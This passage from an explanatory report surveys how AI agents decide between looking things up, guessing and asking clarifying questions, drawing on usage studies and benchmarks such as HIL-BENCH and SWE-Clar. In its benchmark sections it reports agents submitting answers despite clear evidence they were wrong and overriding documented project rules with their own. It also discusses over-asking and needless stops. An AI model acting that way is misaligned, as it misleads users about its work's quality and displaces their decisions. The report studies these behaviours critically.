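An agent can often find a missing fact without asking the user, by opening a file or searching a database, but it can also take actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is just under one in every 100 actions on average, though irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

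### Look it up, decide or ask

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent, "Let customers download their order history," and goes to lunch. The agent can read and change the shop's code and database. It could sort the gaps in the request like this:

| What the request leaves out | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which database table holds the orders | Look it up | The code shows this |
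| How to write dates and prices | Look it up | The shop's other pages already do it |
| The file's name and the order of its columns | Decide | Most choices are fine and easy to change |
| Spreadsheet or PDF | Decide and tell the developer | The agent can add the other format later |
| Whether people who share an account may see one another's orders | Ask before starting | The shop has to set this policy, and the design depends on it |
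| Whether to delete a table of old orders that slows the download | Ask when it comes up | Nobody may be able to restore the table |

Reading the code takes none of the developer's time, so the agent should do that before asking anything. But the code shows only what the shop does now, which may not be what the developer wants. For example, if dates are formatted differently on two pages, the agent still has to choose a format.

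An agent can learn from the code that a couple shares an account, but it can't learn by reading whether the shop wants each of them to see what the other bought as a birthday present. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, part of the documentation for an AI agent, similarly reserves questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". It rules out routine confirmation and questions the agent can answer from the request, the code or a sensible default.

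Pu and colleagues use a formula to rank the details in a request:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the detail, and guessability is how easily an agent could infer it from context. A language model rates each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The location of the orders might get 1 for both, because the job can't succeed without it but the agent can find it. Its priority would then be 0. The policy on shared accounts might get 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which would give it a priority of 1. The researchers designed this score to choose which details to remove from test tasks, so it doesn't account for the downsides of asking or how hard a mistake would be to undo.

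An agent can sort only the gaps it notices, and vague wording can hide them. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. An agent may find it easier to see that something is missing when the phrase is left out. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives another example of this problem, a request to "clean up" some data, which an agent may take to mean deleting every row with a missing value. When agents had only one turn, their most common failure was to silently assume the most likely reading.

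### How often Claude Code stops

Anthropic also studied 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and its stops increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
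|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Unclear requests therefore account for a small share of the stops. A choice between approaches may arise only after the agent has read the code, so a more careful first message wouldn't always have prevented the question. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent could perhaps have asked for some of that context, but the category also includes mistakes that no question would have prevented.

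Anthropic warns against reading too much into these figures. Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as plan mode, which encourages questions before work begins, may affect how often it asks. Claude also sorted the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the sessions by hand. The counts don't show whether the answers to Claude's questions improved the work.

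They also offer little evidence about agents that people leave alone for long. The median stretch of work between a user message and the next stop lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, even at the peak in January 2026. Most of these questions probably reached someone who was still at the keyboard, and waiting for that person's answer delays the work much less than waiting for someone who is at lunch.

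### What the user's expertise adds

People who know the subject should be better at answering an agent's questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This roughly matches the shop example, where the developer sets the policy and the agent chooses the column order.

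Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, not at coding. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified if the user seemed to have got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

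Expertise also helped when things went wrong. After clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, while everyone else did so in 5% to 7%.

These results don't prove that expertise caused the success. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely people framed their directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert. The rating also combines knowledge of the subject with the habit of giving complete instructions, so we can't separate their effects. Still, the results give developers a reason to adapt questions to the user. For example, a novice at the shop might not know whether to store prices as whole cents but could easily say who should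 see the orders.

### When an answer is worth most

Gulati and colleagues tested how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They ran four models on 84 tasks with missing information, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. In some runs the missing information arrived partway through, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measured the value of an answer, not the ability to notice that information was missing.

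The researchers expected an answer to lose value as the agent committed itself to a course:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 12 of the first 20 actions depend on it, an answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start. A missing goal affects almost everything the agent does, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

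The table shows, for two sets of tasks, the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The researchers based the timing on how long the agent took with complete instructions.

| Tasks and missing information | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
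| Using software tools: data source | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Repairing code: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Repairing code: data source | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Repairing code: rules to follow | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check the goal within their first few actions and can ask about data a little later, but not past the halfway point.

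In their summary, they go further and claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none. The coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The formula assumes that finished work can't be undone, but an agent can rewrite code. However, some of the coding tasks were so short that all five messages arrived at the first action, which hides part of any decline. Each row also rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, agents seldom succeeded even with complete instructions, so timing had no clear effect.

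Late answers also waste work. In the coding tasks, agents took an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions before an answer that came 10% of the way through, and 10.4 before one that came 90% of the way through. These are upper limits, because the researchers counted an action as wasted if a fully informed agent hadn't taken it, even if the agent learned something useful from it.

Agents left to decide for themselves tended to ask late. In 300 runs of the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its runs, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so asking in about half of its runs isn't obviously too much for GPT-5.2, though Gulati and colleagues call it an over-asker. Newer models may time their questions differently.

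Agents have more reason to ask first when they build a program from scratch. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) explains that a missing requirement in an existing program often affects only one fix, but in a new program it can affect the overall structure and the other software the program relies on. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build software for a simulated client, the agent must read the client's materials and ask its questions before writing any code. For example, it must find out how people will run the software and what its inputs and outputs are.

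Agents can't ask everything at the start, because some questions arise only during the work. The shop's agent can't ask about a slow table of old orders before it has found one. Planning can help agents ask some of these questions earlier. Pu and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-5.2, and it asked the most questions when it had to write an explicit plan. Planning helped with tasks that agents couldn't complete without the missing information, but a simpler approach had the best success rate overall.

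How often an agent should ask also depends on whether anyone is there to answer. In 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting in a live session and 124 when they described a busy executive. The average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so the model got roughly two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions. Availability wasn't the only difference between the instructions, which also told the model not to guess with the waiting user and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details with the executive.

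### Acting first and checking afterward

People often show their partner a result instead of asking a clarifying question. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 typed conversations from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't touch the blocks. The other, the builder, placed blocks following the architect's instructions.

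Experts marked 40 phrases, such as "that" or "the red end," that could refer to more than one thing. Only one was followed by a clarifying question anywhere nearby. Builders usually acted on their best guess and then asked something like "like that?" Much of the ambiguity was harmless. For example, an architect who says "that's perfect" doesn't need to specify what is perfect.

Builders did ask about missing details. If the architect hadn't mentioned a color, a builder might ask, "what color blocks?" Some also spared the architect some instructions by asking ahead, for example whether a pattern would repeat on the other side. At least one clarifying question appeared in 77% of the conversations, though builders seldom asked about ambiguous wording.

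Acting first sometimes led to rework. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side," the builder guessed wrong and had to make extensive changes. Given the same conversation, a language model asked whether the instruction meant a mirror image. The best model asked about 5 of the 16 ambiguous phrases that referred to blocks, while the human builders asked about none. But the models were required to include a question if anything might be unclear, so this doesn't show how often they would ask on their own. Madge and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work.

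Acting first suited the builders because a block is easy to move and the architect was watching. An agent can create similar conditions by doing a small, reversible piece of the task and showing it to the user before continuing. The shop's agent could export one test customer's orders and ask whether the file looks right. The user could quickly check the date format and columns, but the sample wouldn't reveal the problem with shared accounts unless the test customer used one.

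Experienced Claude Code users seem to move toward this way of working. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. They may also be giving it harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised the agent.

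### Products that ask

Claude Code can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an option can include a visual mockup, which helps with choices such as a page layout. The documentation also explains how to add an "Other" choice so that users can type an answer when none of the options is right. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the code and asks its questions before it proposes a plan for the user to approve.

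Claude Code can also ask for permission, for example before it deletes a file. A permission request shows what the agent is about to do, but not necessarily what it has assumed. The developer at the shop could approve every command and still get a download that spoils a birthday surprise.

Products differ in what happens if nobody answers. Claude Code can wait indefinitely, and developers can let the program close and resume the session later. OpenClaw's *Ask user* sets a time limit between 30 seconds and an hour, after which the agent continues on its best judgment. That is reasonable for choosing a file format, but an agent asking whether to delete the old orders should treat silence as a no.

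OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes how an agent can ask a question and keep working. The agent might ask whether a report is for executives or engineers, gather facts while the question is pending, and wait only when it reaches a step that needs the answer. If the user dismisses the question, the application should tell the model there was no answer so it can decide what to do. With this design, the shop's agent could ask about shared accounts and, while waiting, write the code that formats the file.

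Large jobs can involve several agents, but in Claude Code and OpenClaw, only the main agent can use the question tool. A helper agent that finds a gap in the instructions must guess or report it to the main agent.

### Advice to carry on

Some AI companies' advice to developers favors fewer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* suggested telling the model not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later," but to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user after finishing. That reasoning fails when the action is permanent, because the model can't adjust it later.

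OpenAI's advice for its current models is more careful. *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, and to stop only if the scope changes significantly, something blocks it, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is destructive or irreversible. OpenAI offers developers this optional wording partly because GPT-6.2 Astra may otherwise propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The wording also fits OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, under which agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

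Anthropic puts more emphasis on asking than OpenAI does. It says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. The two companies may differ less in practice, since the shared-account policy would be the user's decision under OpenAI's wording too.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can state an assumption instead of asking a question. *ClarEval* treats "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a condition instead of finding out whether it holds. OpenAI's advice would allow this if the assumption were reasonable and easy to reverse. Stating the assumption may be enough for a program that someone will test in the next minute, but if the program will run unattended on next month's data, everyone may have forgotten the assumption by the time it turns out to be false.

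The user also has to see the assumption. OpenAI warns that progress updates are collapsed once the final answer appears, and advises developers to have the model write that answer as if the user had read nothing else. If the shop's agent mentions only in a progress update that it let everyone on a shared account see all the orders, the developer may read just the final message and put the feature on the live site without knowing this.

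## How tests measure the choice between asking and guessing

It is hard to tell from ordinary conversations whether an assistant asks at the right times, because nobody has written down everything the user wanted. Researchers therefore usually take a task whose requirements they know in full and hide some of them. They can then score whether the assistant asked, whether its questions were useful, and whether the result improved. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

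### Building a test from a complete task

To turn the family trip into a test, a researcher could start with a complete request: two adults and two children, May 14–16, from Boston by train, under $400, with step-free access. The researcher would then:

1. Remove some details, such as the train and the step-free access, and rewrite the rest as a natural request.
2. Give the removed details to a simulated user, a language model that plays the parent and answers questions.
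3. Let the assistant ask, look things up or start planning.
4. Compare its questions with the list of removed details, and its finished plan with the complete request.

Two comparisons help interpret the result. In one, the assistant gets the shortened request and has nobody to ask, which shows how well it plans by guessing. In the other, it gets the complete request, which shows how well it plans when nothing is missing. Without these comparisons, a bad plan might only mean that the assistant is bad at planning, and a good one might mean that the missing details were easy to guess.

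*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used both comparisons to choose its tasks. Experts altered 300 software and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, such as how fast a "quick pit stop" has to be, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The researchers kept a task only if models completed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model completed it close to 90% of the time with every gap filled. They also rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times.

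### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, and 30 of them need a question because it would otherwise guess wrong. It asks about 40 requests, 24 of which needed it. Its precision is the share of its questions that were needed, 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its recall is the share of needed questions that it asked, 24 out of 30, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

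This gives 0.69. An assistant that asks about every request has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 30%, so its F1 is 0.46. Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because an assistant that never asks makes the right choice on the 70 requests that needed no question, yet its F1 is zero.

F1 also depends on the mix of requests. If 90 of the 100 requests needed a question, an assistant that always asked would score 0.95, so scores from tests with different mixes aren't comparable.

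The formula gives needless questions and missed ones equal weight, but users may find one kind worse than the other. The next table uses the ask-or-guess rule to add up the minutes users lose over the original 100 requests. Each question takes half a minute and, for simplicity, always makes the request clear.

| Assistant | F1 | Minutes lost if a wrong guess costs 2 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 200 |
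|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 40 times, 24 of them rightly | 0.69 | 32 | 50 | 1,220 |
| Always asks | 0.46 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never asks | 0 | 60 | 150 | 6,000 |

The assistant with the best F1 saves the most time when mistakes waste little time. When each mistake wastes five minutes, it does no better than an assistant that always asks, and for nonrefundable bookings it does far worse because of the six questions it failed to ask.

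Counting requests also gives the assistant credit for asking the wrong question, such as one about favorite colors when the parent's request needs one about access. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) therefore scores the questions themselves, for relevance and for clarity and brevity. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled all three roles in that test, including the assistant and the judge, so the judge may have favored questions like its own.

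Trinh and colleagues build relevance into the counts:

precision = questions that target a real gap / all questions

recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its F1 is about 0.15. A question that covers two gaps gets credit for only one, which discourages agents from combining questions, even though a user might prefer one interruption to two.

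### Agents that miss most of the gaps

Trinh and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as completed if any attempt succeeded. With complete information, the first four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When the models had to find what was missing and ask about it, they completed 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. The next table covers both kinds of task and includes some models added later.

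| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 0.53 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 0.42 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 0.44 | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 0.30 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 0.43 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 0.40 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 0.34 | 9% |

A higher F1 didn't always mean better results. Kimi K2.6 asked much more precise questions than GLM-5.1 and had a higher F1, but GLM-5.1 found more of the gaps and completed more tasks. Needless questions lower F1 but don't stop an agent from finishing the work.

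The completion rates look worse than the recall figures because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If it has an even chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it finds all four in one of 16 attempts on average, and its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is only about 18%. An agent can therefore find half of the gaps and still fail most tasks. In real work, finding half may be much better than finding none, if the mistakes caused by the missed gaps are easy to fix.

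Agents found many of the gaps only by starting the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't look at the database or its documentation, its recall on database tasks fell from 61% to 11%. Agents also didn't always ask when they noticed a problem. The researchers attributed 20 failed database runs to pursuing the wrong goal or a similar fault. In eight of them, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked.

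### Understanding a client and building what they want

*SWE-Clar* measures what an agent understands separately from what it builds. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each job paid at least $4,000. The agent can ask the simulated client as many questions as it likes before coding. The researchers then copy the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent writes the software and passes only if the software passes every test. In the other, it answers three to seven questions about what the client wants, and a judge model gives full, half or no credit for each answer. Because the runs are separate, the questions in the second run can't give the agent hints about what to build.

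| Model | Clarification score | Tasks with working software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% |

Models that understood more generally built more working software (the correlation was 0.89). With only 100 tasks, the order near the top is uncertain.

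Both models completed far more tasks when they could ask the client questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Some of the gain from asking may come from learning how the tests would run the software, since an agent that doesn't know the expected inputs and outputs could write a sensible program and still fail.

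The clarification score measures asking only indirectly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.4% without any client because it could work out some requirements from the files it had. The score also doesn't penalize needless questions. A separate count measures how much the agents learned by asking. On average, they chose to stop after getting full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, although they could have continued.

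A high clarification score often didn't lead to working software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% but failed 33 of the 100 tasks. Its software met an average of 88.5% of each task's requirements, but a single unmet requirement fails the task. Agents also sometimes explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that failed its test. This happened for 6.1% to 7.8% of requirements across the nine models.

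In one such case, the client wanted the program to reject badly formed records but accept an empty history. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this correctly, but its code converted the records to a list before checking them. This turned one kind of invalid record into a valid empty history, which the program accepted. In another task, the same model's explanation left out what should happen when a search finds nothing, but its code handled that case correctly. A test that scored only agents' explanations of what they understood would miss the bug in the first case and penalize a harmless omission in the second.

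Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's share of working software fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Their clarification scores fell too. *SWE-Clar* suggests that the agents may have mixed up their old assumptions with the client's newer answers, which resembles the trouble chat models have when details arrive one at a time. This is consistent with the finding that agents need to explore before they can notice gaps, because these agents could read the client's files before they started coding.

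### Gaps that the user can't fill

Trinh and colleagues tested only missing details that an agent couldn't find in the project, so asking was the only reliable way to get them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated user who doesn't know the missing requirements, but the agent can discover all of them in the project.

In one example, payments at an online shop keep timing out, and the owner tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so asking wouldn't help. If the agent submits a simple retry, the owner sees a double charge and complains. The agent can then try again, up to four submissions in total.

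The test has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. With complete instructions, the eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the owner's partial instructions, they met all five in only 3% to 28% of tasks on the first submission. Each model's success rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the best model on the first submission, rose from 28.1% to 62.5% after four submissions, still well below the 81.3% it reached with complete instructions.

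Agents told to treat the request as evidence of what the owner needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more requirements on the first submission than agents told to follow it literally. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failures and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own, and in 21 it didn't fix a problem that had shown up in its trial run.

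These partial instructions probably left out more than most real requests do. In 39% of tasks, the opening message covered none of the five requirements, and it never covered more than two. The drop therefore shows how models perform when most requirements are missing, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real developer requests from 31 software projects and kept the original wording. They used the discussion and the developers' eventual solution to identify the points each request had left implicit, an average of 4.5. In one request, a developer complained that a program removed spaces when it imported a certain kind of file, but didn't mention that the fix must not affect other kinds of file.

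The test paired three coding agents with six models each and gave them nobody to ask. They resolved an average of 31.5% of the requests, and the best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. A judge model assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Depending on the pairing, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because of missed requirements, the largest cause of failure for most pairings. An agent that misread a request and also wrote bad code would count only as having missed a requirement, so better understanding alone might not make all of these runs succeed.

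None of these designs fully tests the choice between asking and looking for an answer. An agent that asks about everything could find most of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks, though with lower precision, but would learn little from Liu and colleagues' simulated owner. An agent that only searches the project would have the opposite problem. A test of the choice would have to mix both kinds of gap without telling the agent which was which, and include some requests with no gap.

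### Asking as a good in itself, or as a rule to follow

Some test designers decide in advance that the assistant should ask. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) treat clarifying questions as one way an assistant can support human agency, meaning a person's ability to shape their own future. They used a language model to write 500 requests that each lack crucial information. In one, a traveler with a budget of $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food in a new city but doesn't name the city.

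A judge model starts each reply at ten points. It deducts all ten if the reply contains no questions, four if the questions miss the most important unknown, three if they are confusing, and two if the assistant doesn't explain why it needs the information. The average score across 25 models was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%, so the newer models asked much more often. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but almost any addition to the prompt lowered its score, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

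Every request in the test needs a clarifying question, so an assistant that always asked a good one would get full marks even if it asked too often in normal use. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a useful answer straight away, even if it rests on assumptions, and they warn developers not to treat the score as a target.

Ahmed and colleagues instead tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. A language model wrote prompts to test each rule, and the researchers kept 20 per rule. A judge model then decided whether each reply followed the rule. For the main results, the judge, the rule and the tested model all came from the same developer. In such a test, asking the user a question counts as correct only when the rule calls for it.

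Suppose the parent asks for a cheap trip, and the assistant replies with a draft plan and the note "I've assumed two adults, two children and a car." Sturgeon and colleagues' scoring gives this reply zero because it contains no question. But the reply could pass a test of OpenAI's earlier rule about stating assumptions and asking questions when appropriate, since a draft is easy to change. If the parent adds, "Don't ask me anything, just give me a rough idea," a clear, well-explained question about access could still get ten out of ten for supporting the user's agency, but it would fail a rule that lets users turn such questions off.

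*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) compares each reply with a reference answer. If the reference answer asks for clarification and the assistant answers directly, the judge gives the reply zero out of five. This makes scoring simple, but whoever wrote the reference answer has already decided whether the assistant should ask.

The judge in *SIGMA* (2026) first decides whether a rule is relevant to the conversation, and only then whether the reply follows it. A rule about unclear requests therefore doesn't affect the assistant's score when a request is clear. However, if the judge considers the rule irrelevant, the assistant could ask a needless question without losing points.

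Judges can also apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's rules limited models to general safety advice in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Similarly, if a rule mentions asking questions, a judge could mark down a reply that makes a sensible assumption instead.

Judges often disagree about the same replies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 replies against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from interpreting the rules differently rather than from carelessness, and a phrase like "when appropriate" can be read in many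 ways.

People also disagree when they rate replies. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 replies, covering clarifying questions and five other behaviors. On a similar scale, the judge model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The judge therefore represented the group better than a typical member did, but the group had no strong consensus.

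### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Simulated users are cheap, patient and available for thousands of conversations, but they don't behave much like people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups used a chatbot to plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill.

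| Behavior | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 5% | 99.8% |
| Formal in style | 50% | 78% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Average length of a turn, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 37 | 178 |
| Average number of turns | 4.4 | 3.8 |

People mostly gave no feedback, and they were more likely than simulated users to build a plan step by step. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different sets of tasks and the people talked to chatbots from more developers. But these factors are unlikely to explain such large differences in politeness and length.

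Simulated users' longer turns matter most when testing an assistant's questions. A simulated parent who writes nearly five times as much as a real one may mention the wheelchair when asked about trains, so an assistant could score well with questions that a real parent would answer with only "no car." A simulated user that is always pleased also doesn't show when the questions have become annoying.

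Researchers can limit how much a simulated user reveals. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the simulated user gives the exact missing detail if a question targets a gap, and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question." This makes the scores easy to reproduce, but a real colleague might ask what the agent meant or mention a related problem. The simulated user can also reject a good question. In a check against human labels, it recognized 91% of the questions that people considered relevant, and the researchers added more phrasings for tasks where it did badly.

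In *SWE-Clar*, a second model reviews the simulated client's replies before the agent sees them. It sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision. More than half of those 561 first drafts were wrong, and about 10% were still wrong after revision. Liu and colleagues had their simulated user rewrite 30 messages five times each and checked all 150 rewrites by hand. They found that 96% conveyed exactly the information the simulated user was supposed to have. These checks show that simulated users can follow their instructions, but not that real users would give the same answers.

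The client in *SWE-Clar* has the complete requirements and keeps answering questions. Real users may not know the answer, and the product search study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu showed that they may also get it wrong or give up. Tests like *SWE-Clar* therefore probably overstate how much an assistant would gain by asking real people the same questions.

The gaps in test requests can also be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues criticize tests that deliberately cut details from a complete request, because real requests leave things implicit in different ways. If a researcher deletes "step-free" from the family's brief, the missing detail has a known answer, but a real parent may not have decided what they want or may be mistaken about the train line.

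Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real conversations between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first message omitted something that later proved necessary. An agent could have worked out from the project 52% of the useful requirements that people added later. In this small sample, a test whose answers come from only the user or only the project would therefore cover about half of those requirements.

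The tests of coding agents here use either a simulated user or no user, and the people in Sturgeon and colleagues' study only rated replies. The most direct check against real users is still Pranav M R and colleagues' photograph study, whose participants had the right answers in front of them. A stronger check would give people and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistants, and test whether both groups rank the assistants in the same order.
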